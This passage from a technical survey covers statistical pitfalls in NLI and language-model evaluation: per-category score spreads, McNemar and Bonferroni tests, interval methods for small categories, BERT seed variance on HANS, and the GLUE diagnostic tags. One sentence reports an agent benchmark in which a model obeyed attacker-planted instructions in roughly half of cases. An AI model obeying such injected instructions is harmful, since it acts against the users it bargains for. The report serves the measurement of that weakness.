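Five of DRCN's mismatched scores are also impossible with the released category sizes: 89% on 26 conditionals, 90% on 37 paraphrases, 80% on 39 quantity and time pairs, 87% on 29 coreference pairs and 85% on 58 belief pairs. Rounding twice could explain three of these, but not the paraphrase and coreference scores. All the matched scores are possible. The mismatched scores also look high. Weighted by category size, they average 84%, while DRCN scored 78.4% on the full mismatched test set. The matched scores average 80%, close to its 79.1% on the matched test set. The matched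 scores are therefore safer evidence.

### The spread that sampling error would produce

A low deviation suggests even performance only if an uneven model would usually have a higher one. A useful baseline is the deviation of a model with the same true accuracy *p* in every category. Its measured scores would still differ across categories, because each category contains a limited number of pairs.

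In a category with *n* pairs, the measured score varies around *p* with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If *p* is 0.8, the typical error is about 10 points in a category with 15 pairs and 3 points in one with 144. Averaging the variances over the 13 categories gives the expected squared distance of a score from *p*. The published deviation, however, measures distances from the mean of the 13 scores, which lies a little closer to them than *p* does. Multiplying by 12/13 corrects for this. The spread expected from sampling error alone is therefore

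√( (12/13) × (1/13) × Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ᵢ ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of pairs in category *i*.

For the matched pairs, the values of 1/*n*ᵢ add up to 0.412. With *p* at 0.8, the average variance is 0.16 × 0.412/13 = 0.00507. The correction reduces it to 0.00468, which gives a standard deviation of 0.068, or 6.8 points. DRCN's standard deviation is 6.7 points, so its scores are about as uneven as those of a model that is equally good at every category.

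The formula treats the categories as separate groups of pairs. Overlapping tags make the category scores rise and fall together, which slightly reduces the expected spread. If the tags were assigned independently across 500 matched pairs, the expected spread would be about 6.6.

The expected spread also depends on accuracy, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* rises above one half. For this reason alone, a more accurate model's scores will tend to look more even across categories. The next table therefore uses each model's own category mean as *p*.

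| Model | Matched: published deviation | Matched: expected from sampling error | Mismatched: published deviation | Mismatched: expected from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 16.6 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| DIIN | 10.75 | 7.1 | 8.55 | 7.0 |
| CAFE | 10.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| DRCN | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

These expected values are typical figures, and the deviation would vary between samples of pairs. By a rough calculation, a model with an underlying accuracy of 80% in every category would have a matched deviation between about 4 and 10 points in 95% of samples.

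DRCN's result is consistent with equal accuracy across categories, but the test is too small to rule out moderate differences. If DRCN's true accuracies had a spread of five points, its measured deviation would still be 6.7 or lower about one time in five.

The larger deviations of CAFE and DIIN are weak evidence that their accuracy is uneven across categories. On the matched pairs, CAFE's deviation is at the upper edge of what sampling error would normally produce, and DIIN's is just above it. On the mismatched pairs, both are well within the normal range. Some of the unevenness is probably real, since both models did worse on quantity and time reasoning than overall when the matched and mismatched pairs were combined. That category accounts for half of CAFE's variance on the matched pairs.

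Three of ESIM's matched scores are impossible with the category sizes in the released tags. With those sizes, its standard deviation of 16.6 would be far outside the normal range, but smaller categories would produce a larger spread by chance. The smallest sizes that fit both ESIM's scores and the RepEval table are 6 pairs each for antonyms and quantity/time, 8 each for word overlap and active/passive, 18 for paraphrases and 22 for tense differences. With these six sizes and the released sizes for the rest, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 11, and ESIM's 16.6 would be near the upper end of the normal range. Its scores of 100% on conditionals and 33% on quantity/time together account for about two thirds of its variance, and both could come from just a few pairs.

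ESIM's accuracy seems much more even across larger categories. Williams and colleagues reported it on 15 automatic tags covering the full development set, with hundreds of pairs in even the rarest. The scores run from 69% to 77%, with a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the automatic tags are different and have no category for quantity and time reasoning. Even so, it suggests that small categories cause much of the spread in the 13-tag table. For a model with 80% accuracy, each of the 13 categories would need about 370 pairs to reduce the spread expected from chance to two points.

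### DRCN's lead on quantity and time

Kim and colleagues singled out quantity and time reasoning as one of the most difficult categories. On the 15 matched pairs in this category, DRCN scored 73% (11 correct), while CAFE and DIIN each scored 53% (8 correct).

Those three answers account for most of DRCN's advantage over CAFE in both summary rows. DRCN's 13 matched scores total 23 points more than CAFE's, and 20 of those points come from the quantity and time category. If CAFE had answered three more pairs in that category correctly, its mean across categories would have been 80.4 instead of 78.9, and its deviation 7.2 instead of 10.2. DRCN is ahead in five of the other 12 categories, level in four and behind in three.

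The mismatched half gives some support for a real advantage for DRCN. CAFE's 62% is 24 correct answers out of 39. DRCN's 80% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers, but the nearest is 31. With that figure, DRCN would have about 42 correct answers out of 54 over both halves, against 32 for CAFE. This is more persuasive than the matched result alone, though it relies on DRCN's doubtful mismatched scores.

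Even if the lead is real, nothing in the paper links it to a particular part of DRCN. Kim and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time, but they reported only overall accuracy on SNLI's development set. Removing all the connections that carry earlier layers' outputs upward lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 87.8%. Also removing the comparison between sentences lowered it to 85.3%. The connections clearly help on SNLI, but their effect on reasoning about time is unknown.

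### Testing two models on the same pairs

A good statistical test should take into account that all the models answered the same sentence pairs. If two models answered different pairs, one might do better because its pairs were easier, but using the same pairs cancels out much of that variation.

McNemar's test, a standard method for such data, ignores the pairs that both models label correctly and those that both get wrong, because these do not favour either model. Let *b* be the number of pairs that only DRCN gets right and *c* the number that only CAFE gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these *b* + *c* pairs is like a fair coin toss. The *p*-value (unrelated to the accuracy *p* above) is the probability that such tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference.

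For the 15 matched quantity and time pairs, the published scores show only that *b* − *c* is 3, where *b* is the number of pairs that only DRCN got right and *c* the number that only CAFE got right. The result most favourable to DRCN is *b* = 3 and *c* = 0. If each of those three pairs were equally likely to favour either model, all three would favour the same one with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, which is the *p*-value. CAFE missed seven pairs, so *b* can be at most 7, which makes *c* 4 and the *p*-value 0.55. Whatever the individual answers were, the test gives no good evidence of a difference on the matched pairs. With six pairs all favouring DRCN, the *p*-value would be 0.03, and with five it would be 0.06.

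If DRCN's mismatched score is taken as 31 correct answers, the *p*-value for all 54 pairs could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.12. The exact value depends on how many pairs each model got right that the other got wrong. A file with each model's label for every pair would provide those counts.

### Thirteen comparisons and overlapping tags

A researcher who compares two models in 13 categories has 13 chances to find a striking difference. If the models were equally good in every category and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 13 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 49% of the time (1 − 0.95¹³). Testing only the largest gap, as though it were the only comparison, ignores these extra chances.

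The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 13 tests needs a *p*-value of 0.0038 or less. No model could pass this test against CAFE on the matched quantity and time pairs, because even a perfect score would add only the seven pairs that CAFE missed, giving a *p*-value of 0.016.

This correction may be too strict for quantity and time reasoning, which earlier results had already shown to be a weak category. A researcher could have chosen it before looking at DRCN's scores and tested it alone at the 0.05 level, but DRCN's lead on the matched pairs is not significant even at that level.

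Because the tags overlap, one answer can count in several categories, so DRCN's leads in different categories are not independent. The Bonferroni correction is still valid when tests overlap, but it can be stricter than necessary.

A randomisation test can deal with both problems. For each sentence pair, a program swaps the two models' answers with 50% probability and leaves the pair's tags in place. It then recalculates the 13 differences, scales each by its expected sampling error and records the largest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the biggest difference tends to be when the models are interchangeable. Because each answer stays attached to its tags, the method accounts for the overlap. It needs the models' individual answers, which the published percentages do not provide.

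### Error bars for small categories

Error bars would have made the weakness of these comparisons easier to see, but the usual formula is unreliable for small categories, a problem Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examine in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) holds that averages of many independent observations follow an approximately bell-shaped distribution. The usual interval, a more familiar alternative to the Wilson interval, relies on this approximation and on the observed score giving a good estimate of the true variance. Neither assumption is safe when a category has few questions.

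For example, DRCN answered 23 of 25 matched paraphrases correctly. The usual interval for its accuracy runs from 81% to 103%, which includes impossible values, while the Wilson interval runs from 75% to 98%. The choice of interval matters much less with 103 correct answers out of 129 negation pairs, where the usual interval is 73% to 87% and the Wilson interval is 72% to 86%.

To test the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of answers for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of cases. The usual interval did so in only 92.5% of cases with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers many times, were also too narrow. Resampling does not make up for a small sample.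 If a model gets all 15 pairs right, for example, every resample is also perfect.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for a single accuracy. The Bayesian method initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* correct answers and *m* wrong ones, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *m*), and the interval covers its middle 95%. This gives 48 to 89% for DRCN's 11 correct answers out of 15, and 30 to 75% for CAFE's 8 out of 15. The Wilson interval gives the same figures to the nearest percentage point.

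The Bayesian method also gives an 86% probability that DRCN is more accurate than CAFE on matched quantity and time pairs, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. DRCN is probably better on these pairs, but it would not be surprising if CAFE turned out to be.

When two models answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. In their simulations, the usual paired interval was also too narrow for small sets. Suppose DRCN were right on three pairs that CAFE missed, and CAFE were right on none that DRCN missed. The usual paired interval for DRCN's lead would run from −1 to 41 points, barely including zero. That would be misleading, because the exact coin-toss calculation for the same answers gives a *p*-value of 0.25.

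Bowyer and colleagues also warn against using a benchmark's total size to justify the usual interval formula for its subtasks. Questions in different subtasks are drawn from different populations, so each subtask needs its own interval based on its own number of questions.

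## Mean and spread across 100 training runs of BERT

Error bars of this kind account for the choice of test pairs, but a model's score also depends on chance during training, such as the order of the training examples. Testing one trained copy of a model, as in the DRCN comparison, can't measure this variation. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of BERT and compared their scores in 30 categories. BERT is a neural network that first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task such as NLI.

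### HANS and its three heuristics

The 30 categories come from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a diagnostic set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) presented in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They designed it to test for three heuristics, which are shortcuts that often give a model the right label without it making the inference.

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Pair where this is right | Pair where this is wrong |
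|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
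| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Each heuristic has five subcases in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. For each of the 30 subcases, a program filled a sentence template with nouns and verbs to produce 1,000 pairs. The vocabulary lets almost any noun act on any other, so a model can't find the answer by comparing how plausible the sentences are.

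HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that a model guessing at random among three labels would therefore choose non-entailment two thirds of the time. A score of 67% on non-entailed pairs is impressive only if the model also does well on entailed ones.

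Training on MultiNLI encourages these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not".

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including ESIM and BERT, answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. BERT did best, scoring 39% on one type of non-entailed conjunction but 0% on subject-object swap, where "the doctors visited the lawyer" becomes "the lawyer visited the doctors". Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so their mistakes did not follow the heuristics. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, so the architecture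 can learn these distinctions, at least for sentences of the same form.

### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT's 0% on subject-object swap came from a single training run. For the larger experiment, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, always starting from the same pretrained network. They varied only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

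On MultiNLI's matched development pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to get the same pairs right. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average, and all 100 copies got 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and 526 wrong. The copies split 50 to 50 on only eight pairs. One of these uses the premise about government saving and interest rates from the RepEval example for modal verbs.

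The results on HANS varied far more. The table gives a selection of subcases, in percent.

| Subcase | Gold label | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | Non-entailment | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | Non-entailment | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
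| Conjunction (lexical overlap) | Non-entailment | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | Non-entailment | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | Non-entailment | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Conjunction (lexical overlap) | Entailment | 72 | 92 | 83 | 5 |
| Passive | Entailment | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The earlier 0% on subject-object swap was at the bottom of the range. A researcher who tested that copy would conclude that BERT can't tell who visited whom, while one who tested the best copy would conclude that it usually can. The number of test pairs doesn't explain the difference, because at 19% accuracy the sampling error from 1,000 pairs is only about 1.2 points, while the spread across runs is 17 points.

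### Reading the mean and deviation together

On non-entailed passives, the 100 copies of BERT have a mean accuracy of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 point, so they fail consistently. Every copy predicts that "the senators were helped by the managers" entails "the senators helped the managers". The same copies score 100% on entailed passives. A model that answered "entailment" to every passive would get about the same scores, so the perfect score is not evidence that BERT understands passives.

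The mean is just as ambiguous without the deviation. A mean of 19% could come from 100 copies that each score 19%, or from 19 copies that score 100% and 81 that score 0%. The actual deviation of 17 points lies between the deviations in these two cases.

The mean also limits how large the standard deviation can be. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)). This limit is about 10 points for a mean of 1% and 50 points for a mean of 50%. A low standard deviation is therefore less remarkable when the mean is near 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%.

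The mean and standard deviation don't describe the shape of the distribution. A bell curve with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 17 would give about 13% of the runs a score below zero, which is impossible. The real scores must be lopsided, so a paper should also report the lowest and highest scores or plot every run.

The four combinations of mean and spread support different conclusions:

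| Mean | Spread across runs | Example (mean, deviation) | What one can say about the architecture | What one can say about a single copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Entailed passives (100, 0) | This training reliably produces the right labels. | An untested copy will very probably score high too. |
| Low | Low | Non-entailed passives (1, 1) | This training reliably fails on the category. | An untested copy will very probably fail too. |
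| High | High | Entailed conjunctions (83, 5) are the closest case | This training usually works, but the result depends partly on chance. | It will probably do well, but it needs its own test. |
| Low | High | Subject-object swap (19, 17) | This training sometimes produces part of the skill. | Its score could be almost anything in the range, so it needs its own test. |

The conclusions about architecture apply only to this pretrained network and this training data. The experiment with added HANS-like pairs shows that training on different data can make a model succeed where it had reliably failed. All 100 copies began from the same pretrained weights, so the results leave out variation from pretraining. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining too would make the scores vary more.

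### Why similar test pairs rise and fall together

To find out how common this instability is, Zhou, Nie and colleagues trained eight models, including ESIM and several successors to BERT, ten times each (*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, 2020). Each run used a different seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. They tested every trained copy on three standard NLI datasets and 12 datasets designed for analysis.

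Every model's scores were stable on the standard sets. The least stable sets were usually HANS and two sets of constructed questions about numbers. Adjusted for test set size, RoBERTa-large's deviation was 27 times as large on a numerical stress test as on MultiNLI. Stable scores were again not always good ones. ESIM averaged 49.9% on HANS with a deviation of only 0.15 points, the result a model gets by almost always answering "entailment".

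Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to test pairs whose results change together. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets pair *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The variance of accuracy over repeated runs on *N* pairs is then

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ),

where the second sum covers every two different pairs *i* and *j*. The first term is the variance that would remain if each pair changed between right and wrong independently of the others. Such changes largely cancel out in a big test set. The covariance term measures how far pairs change together, and a larger test set does not reduce it if the new pairs resemble the old ones.

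The table gives the two parts of the deviation for the smaller version of BERT. All deviations are in percentage points, and the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total.

| Test set | Pairs | Mean accuracy | Total deviation | Independent part | Correlated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 9,815 | 84.7 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 62.3 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
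| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 39.0 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 1,384 | 60.3 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, constructed | 8,318 | 39.4 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

EQUATE is a collection of quantitative reasoning tests. Its natural half has fewer pairs than its constructed half but a much smaller deviation, which suggests that the deviation depends more on how uniform the sentences are than on their topic. However, most of the constructed half seems to come from the numerical stress test, so the rows for those two sets are not independent evidence.

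Pairs built from one template share their grammar and much of their vocabulary. If a change in training leads the model to treat the template differently, hundreds of answers can change at once. In HANS, Zhou and colleagues found blocks of strongly correlated pairs that matched the templates.

The scores on subject-object swap show how strong the effect can be. Suppose each of its 1,000 pairs has a 19% chance of being right in a given run. If the pairs were independent, the standard deviation across runs would be √(0.19 × 0.81/1000), or 1.2 points. If they all changed together, it would be 39 points. The observed 17 points would require an average correlation between pairs of only about 0.19. With that correlation, the score on 1,000 pairs would vary across runs about as much as a score on five independent pairs.

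BERT's accuracy on HANS as a whole varies much less between runs than its accuracy on individual subcases. Half of the pairs are entailed, and BERT gets nearly all of those right in every run. Also, a standard deviation of 17 points in one subcase adds at most 0.6 points to the standard deviation of the average over all 30 subcases. The total score can therefore stay nearly the same while accuracy in one category changes greatly from run to run.

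Choosing a better moment to stop training doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues set aside 80% of each analysis set to choose the best saved version of BERT in each run, then tested it on the rest. On the numerical stress test, this raised the mean from 41% to 48% and lowered the deviation from 3.5 to 2.6 points. On a word-overlap stress test, the mean rose from 60% to 66%, but the deviation tripled from 0.9 to 2.7 points. They recommend writing more varied test pairs and reporting both parts of the variance.

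### What separates the runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, later reused the 100 copies to look for differences between the trained networks that MultiNLI scores don't show. They blended the weights of two copies in varying proportions, α*A* + (1 − α)*B*, and computed the blend's loss, a measure of its errors, on MultiNLI. The loss stayed low when both copies did well on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs or both did badly, but it rose clearly when one did well and the other did badly.

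The copies fell into two groups on this measure. Those in the larger group are more sensitive to sentence structure but tend to rely on the constituent heuristic. The smaller group treats a sentence more like an unordered set of words, yet tends to do better on the constituent pairs. Which copy is best can therefore depend on the category, and an average over categories would hide this trade-off.

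More training may not fix a bad run. In a related experiment on recognising paraphrases, Juneja and colleagues found that copies near the boundary between the two groups sometimes moved into the better one, while those deep inside either group became more firmly settled in it.

The copies that do best and worst on lexical overlap differ mainly in their later layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst copies and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of another. The combined networks still did well on MultiNLI if the join came early. If it came after about three quarters of the layers, joining a good copy to a bad one greatly reduced accuracy, while joining two copies from the same group had almost no effect.

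Subnetworks of a single trained copy can show similar variation. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed half the components of one fine-tuned BERT in 12 different ways. The reduced networks all stayed within about three points of the full model on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on HANS pairs with a clause after "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One reduced network scored 41% on subject-object swap and 18% on the "if" pairs, while another scored 20% and 50%.

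All 12 networks kept the same nine attention heads, components that control which words influence one another. Four of the nine connect words that appear in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut would require. But when Bhaskar and colleagues removed these heads from the full model, its HANS results got much worse, so the full model's better answers also depend on them. One explanation for the differences between runs is that every copy learns the shortcut, but copies differ in what they learn on top of it. This is a guess, because the experiment examined parts of one copy and did not compare the heads of all 100.

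### Repeated answers from language models

Researchers often test current language models without fine-tuning them. A run is then one set of sampled answers, and the model may label the same pair differently between runs because its output is partly random.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this variation from the variation between questions. Let *x*ᵢ be the model's average score on question *i* over unlimited attempts, and σᵢ² the variance of a single attempt around that average. If the questions are independent, the variance of the score on *n* questions is

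( Var(*x*) + average of σᵢ² ) / *n*.

The first term exists because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of questions would give a different score. Asking each question *K* times and averaging the answers divides the second term by *K* but leaves the first unchanged.

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and the average σᵢ² is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

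If the model answers with a single word, as it can in NLI, a researcher can avoid sampling by using the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Miller advises against the common alternative of lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero, a model that would be right 60% of the time on a two-choice question is always right, and one that would be right 40% of the time is always wrong. Repeated runs then give the same answer, but scores vary more between questions, and averaging over runs can't reduce that variation. In his example, the variance between questions, Var(*x*), triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

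The formula also needs a correction when questions come in related groups. The clustered standard error treats each group as the independent unit:

√( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the sum is positive and the error bar grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

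The clustered error resembles the covariance term in the BERT experiments, but it describes how far the score would move with the same model and new groups of questions, rather than with a retrained model and the same pairs. For HANS as a whole, the natural groups are the 30 templates. Each subcase has essentially one template, so even 1,000 pairs can't show how the model would handle the same phenomenon in differently built sentences.

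Repeated answers to one question also form a group, and counting them as separate questions makes error bars too small. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software that handles this by resampling whole groups. Its input table records the question, model and score, with optional columns for category and attempt number, so one file is enough to calculate the spread across categories and the spread across runs.

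Results also vary with the prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) lists prompt format, the method of extracting answers and the training seed as sources of variation alongside sampling. If a model samples its answer to each pair separately, chance errors tend to cancel out over a large category. But a new prompt or training run affects every pair and can raise or lower the score for a whole category. Running one prompt 20 times therefore doesn't measure how much the result depends on the prompt's wording.

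Wang also warns that the standard deviation over repeated runs leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Suppose model A always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B always gets the same 52 right. Both scores have zero spread across runs, but model A could easily score higher than model B on another set of 100 questions.

Sampling several answers to each question often helps a lot. Across many pairs of language models, Wang found that sampling usually contributed more to the uncertainty in the difference between two models than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

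### Recent measurements

Few recent measurements use NLI, partly because, as Madaan and colleagues note, researchers rarely use it to evaluate large language models. The closest is from *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), which tests Qwen3.5-27B on Corr2Cause, where the model judges whether a causal claim follows from a description of correlations. With the baseline method, 111 of 1,162 answers changed across three sampling seeds, all of them on the harder problems with five or more variables.

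The choice of seed also affected how a new method, Structured Thinking, compared with the baseline. Structured Thinking raised precision (the share of "yes" answers that were correct) by 8.4 points on one seed but lowered it slightly on the other two. On one of those two seeds, it was right on 32 problems that the baseline missed and wrong on 22 that the baseline got right. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.22 for that split, which is weak evidence of a difference.

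Scores on small categories also vary more between seeds in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf. Qwen3.5-9B's overall success rate was 30%, 30% and 29% on three seeds. Its rate of obeying instructions planted by an attacker, which is based on fewer cases, was 57%, 46% and 47%.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports even larger variation in mathematics, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models over 20 seeds. The variation was largest on two tests with only 30 and 40 questions. The 15-point figure is doubtful because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. It may be the gap between the highest and lowest runs.

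Larger models have the same problem. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one version of RTE, a small two-label NLI set, mean accuracy was about 70% with a standard deviation of 18 points. (The paper calls this figure a variance, but its formula is for a standard deviation.) This suggests that some runs probably failed to learn the task at all, but the paper doesn't list the five scores that would show whether they did.

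### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the spread and on the size of the difference that matters. Suppose a researcher wants to compare BERT with another architecture on subject-object swap, and both have a standard deviation across runs of *s* = 17 points. With *R* runs of each, the difference between their means has a standard error of *s*√(2/*R*). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 0.05 level, *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

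*R* = 2 × 2.8² × *s*²/*d*².

For a difference of 10 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 289/100 = 45.3, or 46 runs of each architecture. A 20-point difference needs 12 runs of each. On the numerical stress test, where BERT's deviation was 3.76 points, nine runs of each would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, so it is only a guide for categories with lopsided scores, such as subject-object swap.

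The researcher must also estimate *s*, and a few runs give a very poor estimate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, reports three training runs. Two scored close to 76% and the third 68.7%, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95% interval for the true deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives these ranges:

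| Runs | True deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Three runs can show that a result is unstable, but not that it is stable. Ten is a more reasonable minimum for a claim about spread, though if 10% of runs fail, a set of ten will still include no failures about 35% of the time.

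For language models with sampled answers, the number of pairs soon becomes the main limit. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a test will detect 80% of the time:

2.8 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*)/*n* ),

where ω² is the variance between questions of the difference in the models' average scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single attempt by models A and B. With his assumptions of evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, ω² is 1/12 (his paper has 1/9, apparently a slip) and the other two variances are 1/6 each.

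For a category with 15 pairs, such as matched quantity and time reasoning in the RepEval sample, the smallest detectable difference is about 47 points with one attempt per pair, 25 with ten, and 21 with unlimited attempts. For the 144 matched modal pairs, the figures are 15, 8 and 7 points.

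## The GLUE diagnostic set

Small categories were already a problem in FraCaS (Framework for Computational Semantics), the first diagnostic set for inference. A consortium of semanticists published it in 1996. It has 346 problems, each with one to five premises, a yes/no question and an answer. "Yes" corresponds to entailment, "no" to contradiction and "don't know" to neutral. Bill MacCartney later turned the problems into NLI pairs by adding hypotheses, according to *Computational Semantics and Evaluation Benchmark for Interrogative Sentences via Combinatory Categorial Grammar* (2023).

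The consortium wanted to test theories of meaning, so the sentences are short and uniform, and the answers require no outside knowledge. For example, a reader can conclude from "Mary used her workstation" that Mary has a workstation and is female. AL Jallad and colleagues list nine main categories: quantifiers (80 problems), time (75), ellipsis (55), plurals (33), comparatives (31), anaphora (28), adjectives (23), attitudes (13) and verbs (8).

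They consider FraCaS too small to support general conclusions. A system that solves six of the eight verb problems has a Wilson interval from 41% to 93%. Even 60 correct answers on the 80 quantifier problems give an interval from 65% to 83%. FraCaS is still used, however, and the French benchmark *COLE* (2025) includes a version of it.

### Four groups and 33 tags

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark of nine language tasks that Wang and colleagues released in 2018. Its separate diagnostic set covers linguistic phenomena taken roughly from FraCaS but uses more varied sentences. The set has 1,104 labelled pairs and 33 fine-grained tags, which fall into four groups. The tagged MultiNLI sample has slightly fewer pairs and only 13 tags.

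| Group | Fine tags | Pairs | Entailment / neutral / contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (word meaning) | 7 | 368 | 42 / 31 / 27 |
| Predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom) | 12 | 424 | 49 / 37 / 14 |
| Logic | 12 | 364 | 35 / 38 / 27 |
| Knowledge and common sense | 2 | 284 | 42 / 26 / 32 |

The group sizes add up to 1,440, so a pair belongs to 1.3 groups on average. The next table explains some of the less familiar tags.

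| Tag | Group | What a model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Lexical semantics | "I did not recognize that X" still entails X, but "I believe that X" does not. |
| Symmetry | Lexical semantics | If John married Gary, Gary married John. If John likes Gary, Gary may not like John. |
| Core arguments | Predicate-argument structure | If Jake broke the vase, the vase broke, but Jake did not. |
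| Intersectivity | Predicate-argument structure | An old surgeon who plays the violin is an old violinist. A skilled surgeon who plays may be a poor one. |
| Restrictivity | Predicate-argument structure | Finishing all the homework due today does not mean finishing all the homework. Getting rid of all those pesky bedbugs does mean getting rid of all of them. |
| Upward monotone | Logic | A more general term preserves the truth: someone with a pet squirrel has a pet. |
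| Downward monotone | Logic | A more specific term preserves the truth: someone with no pet squirrels has no happy pet squirrels. |

Wang and colleagues accept that other researchers might draw the boundaries between categories differently. Their scheme puts quantifiers in two groups, with the replacement of "most" by "many" under word meaning and an inference from all parakeets to one particular parakeet under logic.

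### Pairs in both directions

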